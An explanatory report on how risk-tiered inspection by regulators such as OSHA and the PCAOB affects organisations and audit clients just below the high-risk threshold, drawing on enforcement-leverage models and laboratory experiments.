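# How risk-tiered inspection affects organisations just below the high-risk threshold

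## How risk-tiered inspection works and how it can reach organisations below the line

In risk-tiered inspection, a regulator rations its attention by assigning each organisation a level of risk and inspecting those at higher levels more often or in more depth. The threshold between an upper and a lower tier is a set value of some measured quantity, such as an injury rate, total assets or annual revenue. Regulators of workplaces, banks, food and pollution all use some version of this.

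The lower tier usually holds most of the organisations, so whether a scheme does good overall depends heavily on what happens there. Organisations below the line might improve for fear of joining the upper tier. They might also shrink or misreport to stay where they are, or let standards slip because no one will inspect them.

### Why regulators rank, and what they rank by

Regulators rank organisations by risk because they have too few inspectors to visit them all. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee each year, according to The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024). The union federation AFL-CIO counted 1,651 federal and state inspectors for 12 million workplaces, according to Gaulin's *Navigating the OSHA Enforcement Gap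 as Inspector Levels Hit Record Lows* (2026). At that staffing level, federal OSHA would need 191 years to visit every workplace it oversees once.

A regulator therefore selects which organisations to inspect whether or not it has a rule for doing so. In an interview in The Regulatory Review, *Risk-Based Regulatory Regimes*, the legal scholar Julia Black recalled a legal services regulator that reviewed its inspection patterns and found that staff spent most of the summer visiting firms by the seaside.

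*Really responsive risk-based regulation* (Black and Baldwin, 2010) describes how the ranking usually works. The regulator sets out its objectives and decides how much risk it will tolerate. For each organisation, it then estimates the chance and size of harm, roughly multiplies the two, and turns the result into a score or a band. Inspectors are supposed to spend more time on organisations with higher scores. Some agencies use three bands, while the UK's Financial Services Authority had fifteen categories.

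The score combines inherent risk, which depends on what the business does and, for polluters, where it does it, with management and control risk, which depends on how well the organisation is run, including its compliance record. Agencies weight these very differently. Portugal's environmental regulator multiplied the management score by three to give firms a reason to improve, while the Environment Agency for England and Wales gave management relatively little weight.

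At the extremes, tiers are based either on conduct or on attributes. A conduct-based tier depends on an organisation's record of violations or harm, so an organisation can move to a lower tier by behaving better. An attribute-based tier depends on a feature such as size, or the amount of computation a developer used to train an AI model, which doesn't directly measure how carefully the organisation behaves. The difference matters most near the line, where a firm can stay below a conduct threshold by running a safe workplace but can stay below a size threshold by not growing, even if it is careless.

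In practice, regulators judge a firm's conduct from records, which the firm often keeps itself. According to a post from the Center for Progressive Reform, when OSHA targeted inspections by injury rate alone, it sent inspectors to many fully compliant firms and missed others whose low rates came from inaccurate reporting.

### The case for targeting

High risks tend to be concentrated in a small share of firms, so a well-targeted inspection should prevent more harm than one chosen at random. An OSHA programme that allocated some inspections at random provides good evidence for this. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimated that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%. Using machine learning, they also estimated that inspecting the workplaces with the largest predicted reduction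 in injuries would have averted up to twice as many injuries as OSHA's actual inspections did. Inspecting the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have averted nearly as many.

However, inspecting a lower-risk organisation can sometimes reduce risk more than inspecting the most dangerous one. Black and Baldwin's 2010 article illustrates this with two invented companies. Scatterco presents 90 units of risk, and £5,000 of enforcement reduces that only to 70 because the company is disorganised and spread over many sites. Millco presents 80 units, and the same £5,000 reduces that to 20. A regulator that starts with the highest-risk company would choose Scatterco and achieve a third of the reduction it could have achieved at Millco. If the high-risk threshold were 85, Millco would fall just below it.

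Johnson and colleagues calculate OSHA's potential gains from injuries averted at the workplaces that inspectors visit. The calculation does not cover how other workplaces behave once they can work out that a visit is unlikely. Comparisons between countries offer some reassurance. In *From chasing violations to managing risks*, Blanc (2016) found that Germany had several times as many safety inspections as Britain but worse safety outcomes overall. *Tools for Effective Regulation* (2018) adds France and finds the best outcomes in the country with the fewest visits and the most risk-focused system. But Blanc chose the countries partly for the data available, and concedes that the differences may have many causes. Comparing three countries also does not show what happens to a particular British firm when its inspections stop.

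### Black and Baldwin on the organisations at the bottom

Two years after the Millco example, Black and Baldwin (2012) focused on the lower tier in *When risk-based regulation aims low*. They worked with the environmental regulators of England and Wales, Scotland, Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland, and concluded that regulators need a separate, deliberate strategy for low-risk organisations.

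They argue that "low risk" means "low priority", because the label reflects an organisation's place in the agency's queue, which depends on more than danger. Divisions inside an agency rate their own risks higher to win staff. An agency may call only as many risks "high" as it has people to handle. Since resources are nearly zero-sum, more visits to high-risk organisations mean fewer visits elsewhere.

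Their most useful distinction is between inherently low-risk and net low-risk activities. An inherently low-risk activity cannot do intolerable harm even without controls. A net low-risk activity could, but good management keeps the risk low. Either kind of risk may be stable, or may change or accumulate over time. The problem is mostly with net low risks that can change. When managers become complacent or the regulator cuts its visits, the controls that kept the risk score low get weaker. A regulator with no system for noticing such changes may miss a serious danger. Small harms can also add up. One farm washing out its milking parlour barely affects a river, but the combined effect of thousands of farms doing it is significant.

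Black and Baldwin do not predict that every neglected organisation will get worse. They cite studies in which inspections had little effect on compliance, and in which longer gaps between visits made little or no difference to how fast compliance declined. They see the main difficulty as spending little on low risks while still noticing when those risks change or add up. Officials who answered their survey thought their agencies were generally good at noticing this, though many said that doing so was very challenging and often took a complaint. The four agencies mostly used the same tools on low-risk sites as on high-risk ones, but less often or less intensively.

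One proposed alternative is a grid that matches the type of low risk with the organisation's willingness and ability to comply. It was tried on septic tanks, of which Ireland alone had over 300,000, at a workshop where regulators judged that most owners had little motivation or expertise and that the risk was net low but liable to accumulate. There were too many tanks to inspect routinely, so the group settled on sampling nearby water, a small number of random checks, self-certification and information campaigns. Ireland's environmental agency later built its national septic tank plan on this approach, according to LSE's *Risk based regulation*.

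Commercial inspections can also fill the gap. In England, the Environment Agency cut its own visits to pig and poultry farms in an assurance scheme from twice a year to once every three years. Commercial assurance companies inspected the same farms annually and passed on their findings. Black and Baldwin also note that random inspections can be an effective deterrent if the regulator publicises them.

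Without such measures, targeting can gradually become a simple withdrawal of inspection. *Regulatory inspection and the changing legitimacy of health and safety* (Almond and Esbester, 2018) traces this in Britain, where workplace safety inspections fell from 481,000 in 1975 to 246,000 in 1985. In 2013–14 the Health and Safety Executive inspected 23,470 premises. A 2005 Treasury review encouraged the later cuts, on the theory that well-behaved firms deserve "earned autonomy".

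### An example with 40 visits

Suppose a regulator oversees 100 organisations and can make 40 visits a year. At first it picks organisations at random, so each has a 40% chance of a visit. Complying with the rules costs 30. An organisation that breaks them pays a fine of 100 if it is inspected, so its expected fine is 40. This is more than the cost of complying, so an organisation that cares only about money complies.

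Now the regulator puts 20 organisations in an upper tier and visits all of them. It spreads its other 20 visits over the remaining 80, whose chance of a visit drops to 25%. The expected fine for a lower-tier organisation is now 25. This is less than the 30 it costs to comply, so the organisation stops complying solely because its chance of a visit fell.

If compliance also costs upper-tier organisations 30, the regulator has gained nothing, because those 20 were already complying. Targeting makes sense when upper-tier organisations need a larger expected fine before they comply. Suppose compliance costs each of them 60. They broke the rules when the expected fine was 40, but they comply now that a visit is certain. The regulator has gained 20 compliant organisations and lost 80, which reduces total harm only if an upper-tier violation does more than four times as much harm as a lower-tier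 one.

The regulator could also have chosen not to inspect every upper-tier organisation. With 15 visits for the upper tier (a 75% chance of inspection each) and 25 for the lower tier (about 31%), the expected fines are 75 and 31, and everybody complies. The damage in this example therefore comes from how many visits the regulator moved to the upper tier. A budget cut to 30 visits, with 20 reserved for the upper tier, would make it worse by reducing the lower tier's chance of inspection to 12.5%.

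Real organisations don't know their odds this exactly, and many comply out of habit or conscience. The calculation also changes when a violation this year raises the chance of a visit next year, a case covered by repeated-game models of targeting.

### The channels

Neglect means a drop in attention to the lower tier by the regulator or by the organisation itself. A falling chance of an inspection visit is one form of it. Risk-tiered inspection can also affect organisations in other ways that add to the effect of neglect or offset it.

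General deterrence occurs when organisations that inspectors did not visit improve because others were inspected or punished. For example, a factory manager might fix the guard rails after reading about a fine at another factory across town. Avoidance of the threshold occurs when an organisation changes its size, behaviour or paperwork to stay in the lower tier. Displacement of effort is a shift of care or resources from work that inspectors are unlikely to see to work that they probably will see. Task-related anxiety is worry about bad consequences strong enough to interfere with judgement on the task. One laboratory experiment on auditors has tested whether this happens. Researchers use "spillover" for any effect of an inspection, good or bad, beyond the organisation or piece of work inspected.

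An organisation below the line differs from a low-risk piece of work inside an organisation that does get inspected. Suppose inspectors always open an accounting firm's files on its riskiest clients. The firm can move its best people from a low-risk client to a risky one, and the low-risk client's audit suffers. A small company in the lower tier may have no inspected work to move people to. It may become less careful, or it may worry about growing into the upper tier. We can therefore infer little about the small company from evidence of displacement inside the accounting firm.

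### How researchers measure the effects, and a trap

Inspectors target more dangerous organisations, so simply comparing inspected organisations with the rest can't isolate the effect of inspection. A randomised trial avoids this problem by choosing whom to inspect at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson found that injury rates fell 9.4% at randomly inspected employers compared with controls (*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, 2012).

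Without a randomised trial, researchers often use regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above a cut-off with cases just below it. If the line is an injury rate of 7, workplaces at 7.1 and 6.9 probably differ very little apart from their tier, so the tier probably caused any gap in their later injuries. The method fails if organisations can choose their side of the line. One warning sign is bunching, where more organisations fall just under the threshold than expected from a smooth distribution. Bunching is also evidence of avoidance, but it does not on its own show whether organisations really changed their behaviour or only misreported.

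The trap is that a just-above/just-below comparison treats the lower group as a picture of life without the scheme. But the scheme affects the lower group too. Suppose it leaves each organisation just above the line with 5 fewer injuries and each one just below with 2 more. The comparison subtracts one effect from the other:

(−5) − (+2) = −7

The study reports a benefit of 7 per organisation, but the upper group gained only 5 and the lower group lost 2. With equal numbers in each group, the average organisation gains 1.5. If the same effects held in the earlier example, with 20 organisations in the upper tier and 80 in the lower, the upper tier would have 100 fewer injuries and the lower tier 160 more, a net increase of 60.

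The comparison can also understate the scheme's benefit. If general deterrence leads to 2 fewer injuries in the lower group, the comparison shows a benefit of only 3. Randomised trials have the same weakness whenever the controls hear about the visits and react.

To measure what happens below the line, researchers can compare organisations there with a group the scheme has not affected, such as the same organisations before it began or similar ones in a place without it. They can also measure outcomes at neighbouring organisations. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used OSHA's cut-off rule for publicising violations to study whether other facilities improved after a publicised case. In an early draft, Johnson (2014) estimated the effect on the establishment named in a press release separately from the effect on its peers, which a simple comparison across the line cannot do.

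## Inspection schemes that target past violators

Studies of environmental regulation in the United States and Canada found high compliance even where inspections were rare and fines were small. Under those conditions, a firm that compared one year's expected fine with one year's cost of complying, as in the example with 40 visits, would break the rules. The economist Winston Harrington offered an explanation in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (1988): a regulator can get more compliance from the same fines if the result of today's inspection affects how often it inspects the firm in future.

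### Harrington's model

Harrington's regulator inspects a lower tier rarely and an upper tier often, with bigger fines in the upper tier. If an inspector catches a lower-tier firm violating, the firm moves up. If an inspector finds an upper-tier firm complying, the firm has some chance of moving back down. An upper-tier firm that violates stays there. Inspections always reveal the truth, and the firm knows which tier it is in. The symbols are:

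- c, the cost of complying for one period
- p₁ and p₂, the chance of an inspection in the lower and upper tiers
- e₁ and e₂, the expected fine for violating in each tier (the chance of inspection times the fine)
- r, the chance per period that a complying upper-tier firm returns to the lower tier, which equals p₂ times u, the chance that a clean inspection earns a return
- β, the discount factor, a number below 1 by which the firm multiplies a cost that falls one period later

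The firm tries to minimise its expected total cost over an infinite number of periods. The formulas here are rearranged from *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006). A firm that always complies pays c every period, for a total of c/(1−β).

A firm that never complies pays e₂ every period once it reaches the upper tier, because it never gets out. From there its total is e₂/(1−β). Starting in the lower tier, its total is

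[(1−β)e₁ + βp₁e₂] / [(1−β)(1−β+βp₁)]

A firm that complies only in the upper tier moves back and forth. Let A₁ and A₂ be its total costs starting from the lower and upper tiers. Each is this period's cost plus the discounted cost of wherever the firm ends up next:

A₁ = e₁ + β[(1−p₁)A₁ + p₁A₂]

A₂ = c + β[rA₁ + (1−r)A₂]

Solving the pair gives

A₁ = [(1−β+βr)e₁ + βp₁c] / [(1−β)(1−β+βp₁+βr)]

A₂ = [(1−β+βp₁)c + βre₁] / [(1−β)(1−β+βp₁+βr)]

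Both are weighted averages of e₁ and c, divided by 1−β. They are therefore below c/(1−β) whenever e₁ is below c, which means that complying all the time is cheapest only if c is no more than e₁. Setting A₂ equal to e₂/(1−β) gives the other cutoff. Complying in the upper tier beats never complying as long as c is no more than

e₂ + βr(e₂−e₁)/(1−β+βp₁)

The term after the plus sign, which economists call leverage, is the extra cost a firm will bear, above the expected fine, for a chance of leaving the upper tier. Firms with compliance costs below the lower cutoff always comply, firms with costs above the higher cutoff never do, and those in between comply only in the upper tier. Complying only in the lower tier is never the cheapest strategy.

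### A firm that complies to earn its way out

One of Cason and Gangadharan's experimental settings works well as an example. Complying costs 200 per period. The chance of inspection is 20% in the lower tier and 50% in the upper tier, and the fines are 50 and 300. The expected fines are therefore 10 and 150, both less than the cost of complying. A clean inspection in the upper tier earns a return 90% of the time, so r is 45%, and β is 0.9. The firm's total expected costs are:

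| Strategy | Starting in the lower tier | Starting in the upper tier |
|---|---|---|
| Always comply | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Comply only in the upper tier | 599 | 877 |
| Never comply | 1,000 | 1,500 |

In the upper tier, complying costs the firm 50 more this period than the expected fine. But complying also gives it a 45% chance of starting the next period in the lower tier, where its future costs are 277 lower. After discounting, that chance is worth about 112, so the firm complies. It would comply at any compliance cost up to 352.5.

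Over time the firm spends 69% of periods in the lower tier, where it always violates, and complies in the other 31%. The regulator makes about 29 inspections per 100 firms per period. If it spread the same inspections evenly and charged every violator it caught the maximum fine of 300, the expected fine would be 88 and none of these firms would ever comply. Targeting therefore increases total compliance, but all remaining violations are in the lower tier.

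The regulator can't easily fix this, because lenient treatment in the lower tier is the reward that makes upper-tier firms comply. If it raised the lower-tier fine from 50 to 300, firms with costs between 10 and 60 would start complying in both tiers. But moving to the lower tier would then be worth less, so the cutoff for complying in the upper tier would fall from 352.5 to about 280, and a firm with a cost of 300 would stop complying altogether.

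The threat of moving to the upper tier does not improve compliance in the lower tier. A lower-tier firm complies only if its compliance cost per period, c, is below e₁, the same cutoff as if the upper tier did not exist. This is because a firm that moves up can comply until it gets out, at the same cost per period that it would have paid to comply all along. The result depends on heavy inspection imposing no extra cost on firms that comply. If being in the upper tier also cost a firm 100 per period in staff time or lost customers, the cutoff for always complying would rise from 10 to about 46. A public list of upper-tier firms could therefore improve compliance in the lower tier, even though extra visits alone do not.

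### How far to trust the model

Harrington's results rely heavily on all firms being identical and the regulator knowing their costs. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, shows that the results do not necessarily hold when the regulator doesn't know those costs. Harrington's model also keeps inspection rates fixed however many firms violate, but a real agency with a full upper tier might be unable to make the visits it had threatened. Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon (2020), in *Making the Most of Limited Government Capacity*, describe how this can trap a regulator, because limited enforcement deters a few isolated violators but has little effect once most people are violating.

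*Regulatory dealing* offers a rival explanation for high compliance despite small fines, in which an agency tolerates violations in some contexts to get more compliance in others.

Cason and Gangadharan note that some field evidence fits Harrington's account. Helland (1998) found that American pulp and paper firms caught in violation were then inspected more often for one or two quarters. Eckert (2004) found that inspections of Canadian petroleum storage sites deterred later violations, but only slightly. Researchers rarely have field data on what uninspected firms are doing, so much of the direct evidence comes from laboratory experiments.

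### Friesen's random entry

Lana Friesen's *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (2001), which became a journal article in 2003, sets out the two-tier scheme that reaches a given compliance rate with the fewest inspections. The regulator moves firms into the upper tier at random and inspects only that tier. A firm can leave the upper tier only by passing an inspection, and one pass is enough.

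This works because lower-tier inspections in Harrington's scheme serve mainly to move firms into the upper tier, and a lottery does that without inspections. With the same compliance cost of 200, maximum fine of 300 and target of 31% compliance, Friesen's scheme moves each lower-tier firm up with a probability of 13% per period and inspects 30% of the upper tier. That takes about 9 inspections per 100 firms per period, while Harrington's scheme needs at least about 16.

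Under Friesen's scheme, every firm in the lower tier violates and none is inspected. That might be tolerable for minor paperwork rules, but it would be alarming for Black and Baldwin's net low-risk sites, which are safe only while they are well managed. The scheme also becomes infeasible when compliance is very expensive or the regulator wants a high compliance rate, because firms that must spend most of their time in the upper tier gain little by leaving it. Harrington's scheme works in some of these cases, but neither scheme beats inspecting every firm at the same rate if the goal is full compliance.

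### Laboratory tests

Clark, Friesen and Muller (2004), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Regulator*, compared Harrington's and Friesen's schemes with random auditing. They found a trade-off between increasing compliance and reducing inspections. Friesen's scheme needed slightly fewer inspections, while Harrington's did well on compliance per inspection. Under Harrington's scheme, participants complied 12% of the time in the lower tier and 75% in the upper tier.

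Cason and Gangadharan then tested Harrington's scheme under seven combinations of compliance cost and chance of return. Their 114 participants, all Purdue University undergraduates, each chose 61 times whether to comply or violate, facing the inspection rates and fines from the example above. After each period there was a 90% chance that the same conditions would continue, which mimics a discount factor of 0.9. The table gives the share of choices in which participants complied.

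| Cost of complying | Chance that a clean inspection earns a return | Lower tier | Upper tier | Where the model predicts compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 90% | 83% | 85% | Both tiers |
| 100 | 10% | 27% | 78% | Upper tier only |
| 100 | 90% | 17% | 82% | Upper tier only |
| 200 | 10% | 14% | 51% | Neither |
| 200 | 90% | 11% | 63% | Upper tier only |
| 375 | 10% | 10% | 19% | Neither |
| 375 | 90% | 7% | 36% | Neither |

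Participants in the lower tier violated at least 73% of the time, except in the setting where compliance cost almost nothing. They violated more often as they gained experience. When compliance cost 200 and return was likely, lower-tier compliance fell to 4% in the last three of the seven rounds, while upper-tier compliance rose to 71%.

A better chance of returning to the lower tier increased compliance in the upper tier at all three compliance costs and made no significant difference in the lower tier, as the model predicts. But people did not switch abruptly from complying to violating at the model's cutoffs. Cason and Gangadharan could explain most of the pattern by assuming that people make mistakes, and make fewer of them when they would lose more money. Assuming risk aversion as well did not improve the explanation. These mistakes are a problem for a regulator trying to save inspections,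 because the versions of both schemes that use the fewest inspections leave upper-tier firms almost indifferent between complying and violating. People who make such mistakes would then comply only about half the time.

The stakes were tiny (a fine of 300 was worth 20 US cents), and the participants were students deciding alone rather than companies. Each participant had just one thing to comply with, unlike the auditors in other experiments who divided their effort among several clients.

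A tax experiment by Alm and colleagues (1993), which Cason and Gangadharan describe, suggests that organisations could reach the lower tier by complying temporarily. When getting caught led to audits of future periods, participants could cheat until they were caught and then report honestly until the extra audits ended. Compliance was higher when getting caught led to audits of past periods, because participants couldn't undo old cheating. Tax agencies can do this by reopening old returns, but an environmental regulator usually can't go back and measure last year's emissions.

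### Contests to avoid an audit

Other researchers replaced the fixed tiers with competition between firms. *Regulatory enforcement with competitive endogenous audit mechanisms* (Gilpatric, Vossler and McKee, 2011) develops and tests two schemes that select firms for audit by comparing them with one another. *Regulatory Performance of Audit Tournaments and Compliance Observability* (Cason, Friesen and Gangadharan, 2014) provides the most useful evidence on firms that escape inspection.

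In one experiment, 120 students played in groups of five for 25 periods. Each student chose how much to produce, which earned money but harmed the group, then reported that output and paid a charge on each unit reported. The computer always inspected two of the five. In half the groups, it picked them at random. In the other half, it estimated each student's output to within 17 units and inspected the two whose estimates most exceeded their reports. In these groups, hiding one more unit raised a student's chance of inspection by about 3 percentage points when everyone was hiding the same amount.

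Students in the contest hid about a third as much output as those facing random inspection. Uninspected students in the contest hid 3.3 units on average, compared with 14.9 under random inspection. Inspected students in the contest hid more than uninspected ones, at 5.7 units, so the contest also directed inspections at the worse offenders. Between 70% and 90% of students under-reported in a typical period under both systems, and the contest mainly reduced how much they hid. Showing everyone's photographs and the inspected students' actual output made no significant difference.

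The contest worked on uninspected students because none of them could count on being below a threshold when choosing what to report. A firm in Harrington's lower tier knows that its chance of inspection this period is 20% whatever it does, whereas a student's chance depended on the current report. A contest requires a regulator that can estimate conduct independently before it inspects. Inspecting two in every five is also far beyond what OSHA can manage, and a small chance of inspection would leave less to compete over.

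Gilpatric, Vossler and Liu extended this idea in *Using competition to stimulate regulatory compliance* (2015) by having participants compete to avoid being targeted in future audits, which combines a contest with Harrington's use of past behaviour. They found that the incentives worked broadly as the theory predicted and that competition could have important advantages. In *Compliance and Truthfulness* (2023), Goeschl, Oestreich and Soldà found that a competitive scheme, unlike random audits, can use what firms know about one another's emissions.

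### When the tier depends on size instead of conduct

In Friesen's general version of the model, the extra incentive to comply, or leverage, is proportional to how much complying raises a firm's chance of leaving the upper tier. If an attribute such as size decides the tier, complying does not change that chance, so there is no leverage. Each firm then compares only its cost of complying with the expected fine in its own tier. In the numerical example, the compliance-cost cutoff in the upper tier falls from 352.5 to 150, and the firm with a cost of 200 violates in both tiers.

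That firm also has a new reason to stay small. It expects to pay 150 per period in fines above the threshold and only 10 below it, so it would give up as much as 140 per period in profit to avoid crossing. A firm that would comply on either side saves nothing by staying below. In this model, a size threshold therefore discourages growth among the firms least willing to comply, which is one reason to look closely at cases such as Spanish firms near the tax agency's revenue threshold. Firms in a contest based on size would similarly compete to be smaller instead of more honest.

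Entry to the upper tier can be more flexible than exit. Friesen's firms enter by lottery but still have an incentive to comply, because they must do so to leave. A regulator could therefore use size to decide which firms enter the upper tier and keep some of that incentive by rewarding clean inspections with a period of lighter treatment. *The Harrington Paradox Squared* proposes another combination, basing the tier on both a firm's compliance record and whether it has adopted cleaner technology. Technology is an attribute like size, but one that the regulator wants firms to change. The paper's model predicts both stronger deterrence and faster adoption.

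## Auditors who expect inspectors to pick their riskiest clients

The firms in Harrington's model have only one thing to comply with, whereas an accounting firm has many clients, and inspectors check its work for only a few of them. A client whose audit will probably not be inspected is much like an organisation in the lower tier, except that it competes for its auditors' time with clients whose audits are more likely to be inspected.

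In an audit, outside accountants check whether a company's financial statements contain a misstatement, meaning an error large enough to matter to investors. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Congress set up the PCAOB, a nonprofit, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals.

### How the PCAOB chooses firms and audits

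The PCAOB first sorts audit firms by how many listed companies they audit. It inspects firms every year if they regularly audit more than 100, and at least once every three years if they audit 100 or fewer, according to the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*. Only 14 of the 171 firms in the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) had annual inspections.

Inspectors then choose individual audits within each firm, mainly by the risk of a misstatement, and usually examine the hardest parts of each. They reviewed parts of just over 800 audits in 2024. At each of the largest firms, they look at about 50 of roughly 1,000 audits a year, according to Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly* (2018).

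The inspectors judge the auditor's work, not the client's accounts. Their most serious criticism is that the auditor signed off without enough evidence, which they found in 39% of the audits they reviewed in 2024. The accounts may still be correct in these cases. The PCAOB publishes these deficiencies without naming the client. It keeps criticisms of an audit firm's overall quality controls confidential if the firm fixes the problem within 12 months.

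Houston and Stefaniak (2013) surveyed 107 audit partners at large firms, all of whom had been through an inspection. Partners reported that bad results hurt their pay, promotion and reputation. Most tried to predict which of their audits inspectors would choose.

Auditors have plenty of public information to help them predict which clients inspectors will pick. In *Deciphering the PCAOB Inspection Process*, the accounting researcher Min Shen and three co-authors used public logs to see which companies' filings people at the PCAOB had looked up between 2007 and 2016. They built a model from public information that came close to predicting which clients of the accounting firm KPMG the PCAOB would choose. Shen explains in George Mason University's *Peeking behind the PCAOB's curtain* (2025) that inspectors pick very large companies almost every year. They are also drawn to companies that have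 a new chief financial officer or have switched from one of the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) to a smaller one.

Between 2015 and 2017, a senior KPMG partner illegally obtained the PCAOB's confidential inspection selections from former PCAOB employees who had moved to KPMG or wanted jobs there. The researchers used 40 client names from the trial transcripts to check their method.

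They also found no association between the inspections their model predicted and later restatements, which are corrections to accounts a company has already published. An audit that inspectors are unlikely to choose may therefore still be risky. The researchers think the PCAOB relies too much on conspicuous events that already indicate a poor audit.

### Bhaskar's experiment

Lori Bhaskar, an accounting researcher at Indiana University, tested how this targeting affects clients that inspectors usually ignore. *How do Risk-Based Inspections Impact Auditor Behavior?*, accepted for publication in 2019, reports an experiment with 105 undergraduates. Bhaskar excluded nine who misunderstood the penalty for approving bad accounts, leaving 47 who faced inspections and 49 who did not.

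The instructions avoided any mention of auditing. Students were "verifiers" who checked the value of "assets" for "sellers", and a computer played everybody else. In auditing terms, each of the 20 rounds went as follows:

1. The student received two clients, a safer one with a 20% chance of a misstatement and a riskier one with a 40% chance.
2. The student spent between one and five units of effort on each client, with a limit of six units in total. Effort cost money, and the student kept whatever he or she did not spend.
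3. The computer reported whether each client's accounts looked clean or misstated. More effort made it less likely to miss a misstatement. A warning of a misstatement was correct 90% of the time.
4. The student approved or rejected each set of accounts. Rejecting always cost 500, to represent an unhappy client. Approving was free unless the accounts contained a misstatement, in which case the student had a 50% chance of losing 6,000.
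5. Students in the inspection group had a 50% chance of a review of one client, which fell on the riskier client 95% of the time.

In each round, the riskier client had a 47.5% chance of inspection and the safer client a 2.5% chance. A reviewed student paid a flat 150 plus a fine that depended on effort. At the end, the experimenter read out everyone's fines to the group, starting with the largest.

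| Units of effort | Cost | Misstatements missed, safer client | Misstatements missed, riskier client | Fine if reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350 | 20% | 40% | 150 |
| 2 | 375 | 16% | 28% | 125 |
| 3 | 400 | 8% | 16% | 100 |
| 4 | 450 | 7% | 14% | 75 |
| 5 | 500 | 6% | 12% | 0 |

Bhaskar measured the quality of the students' judgement by how often they approved accounts after a warning. Approving them was a poor decision in both groups and for both clients, because it cost 2,700 on average (a 90% chance of a misstatement, times a 50% chance of detection, times 6,000), whereas rejecting them cost 500.

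### Why the best choices were the same with and without inspection

A student who wanted to earn as much as possible would put three units of effort into each client and follow every signal, whether or not anyone might inspect the work. Bhaskar chose the numbers so that the same choices would earn the most in both groups.

Suppose a student raises effort on the riskier client from three units to five. The extra effort costs 100 and cuts the share of misstatements missed from 16% to 12%. Catching a misstatement saves 2,500 on average (an expected penalty of 3,000, minus the 500 cost of rejecting the accounts). With a 40% chance of a misstatement, the extra effort saves 40% × 4% × 2,500 = 40, so the student loses 60 overall.

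With inspection, using five units also removes a 47.5% chance of a fine of 100, which is worth another 47.5. The student still loses money, but only 12.5. The limit of six units adds a small loss, because five units on the riskier client leave only one for the safer client.

So inspection did not change the best level of effort, but it greatly reduced what students lost by working too hard on the riskier client. In Cason and Gangadharan's experiment, people made more mistakes when mistakes cost them less. Bhaskar's students might therefore have worked harder on the riskier client under inspection even if they felt no psychological pressure.

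That objection does not apply to the approval decisions. Fines depended only on effort, so approving accounts after a warning had the same expected cost in both groups.

### What happened to the safer client

Inspection led students to work harder on the riskier client, raising average effort from just below three, the best level, to just above it. Effort on the safer client fell slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. These averages are adjusted for the round and the semester the student took part in.

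| | No inspection | Inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Effort on the safer client | 2.40 | 2.27 |
| Effort on the riskier client | 2.54 | 3.38 |
| Poor decisions after a warning, safer client | 7.3% | 15.1% |
| Poor decisions after a warning, riskier client | 9.1% | 7.3% |

There is little sign here that students shifted effort from the safer client to the riskier one. Without inspection, they used about five of their six units, so most of the extra effort came from units they would otherwise have left unused.

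Any harm to the safer client came through worse judgement. Poor decisions on it doubled, but the evidence that inspection caused this is weak. The one-tailed p-value, which is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large in the direction Bhaskar predicted if inspection had no effect, was 0.064. A two-tailed test, which counts differences in either direction, would give about 0.13. The one-tailed p-value rose to 0.116 when Bhaskar excluded rounds in which a student was already bankrupt and so had little left to lose.

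The result is uncertain mainly because safer clients rarely produced warnings. Each student saw only two or three of these warnings in the whole experiment. Bhaskar's unadjusted percentages correspond to 16 poor decisions out of 113 warnings with inspection and 11 out of 125 without, so a few different decisions would have removed the effect.

Warnings about the riskier client were more than four times as common. On that client, students made 33 poor decisions out of 551 with inspection and 55 out of 536 without. Across both clients, the inspected group made 49 poor decisions, compared with 66 in the other group. The improvement on the riskier client was not statistically significant either, but these totals do not suggest that inspection made the students worse auditors overall.

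There is better evidence that inspection affected poor decisions differently on the two clients (p = 0.021). Students in the inspected group made more poor decisions on the safer client than on the riskier one (one-tailed p = 0.013). But inspection could have produced this gap by improving decisions on the riskier client as well as by worsening them on the safer one. Comparisons of organisations just above and just below a threshold have the same problem.

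A preliminary study with 44 people found a larger effect. Poor decisions on the safer client rose from 2.4% without inspection to 19.3% with it (one-tailed p = 0.006). Together, the two studies are stronger evidence of a real effect than the main study alone. But warnings in the preliminary study were always correct, so a student who approved the accounts despite a warning knew that they contained a misstatement and was gambling that nobody would find out. That looks more like deliberate misreporting than muddled judgement. Bhaskar replies that inspection did not change the odds of this gamble, so it gave students no new reason to take it.

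### Did anxiety cause the mistakes?

Bhaskar's explanation starts with an old finding in psychology that pressure improves performance up to a point and then harms it. Mild pressure makes people pay more attention, but intense pressure makes them anxious about the task.

According to attentional control theory (Eysenck et al., 2007), anxiety interferes by making people's attention depend less on their own goals and more on whatever stands out. An anxious person with two tasks therefore focuses on the one connected to the threat, which for an auditor is the client inspectors will probably choose. The extra attention may make up for the effects of anxiety on that client's audit. The other client gets no extra attention, and the auditor, still anxious, relies more on rough rules of thumb.

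To test this, Bhaskar questioned the students after their last decisions. Three of the questions formed a measure of "perceived inspection risk", although none mentioned inspection. They covered how important it was to report accurately on each client, how much pressure the student felt to do so, and how much pressure the student felt to use at least three units of effort. With inspection, the average score rose from 5.99 to 7.65 for the riskier client and did not rise for the safer one.

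Students answered one question about their anxiety, on a scale from 1 (relaxed) to 5 (nervous). The average was 2.40 without inspection and 2.62 with it. This difference was not statistically significant (one-tailed p = 0.199), so the experiment did not show that inspection made students more anxious on average.

Bhaskar's case for anxiety as the explanation rests instead on a statistical model with three linked steps. Inspection was associated with more perceived pressure on the riskier client, students who felt that pressure were more nervous, and nervous students made more poor decisions. Each link was statistically significant, the last with a one-tailed p-value of 0.03. But random assignment supports a causal reading of only the first link. People who worry more in general might also make more mistakes for some other reason.

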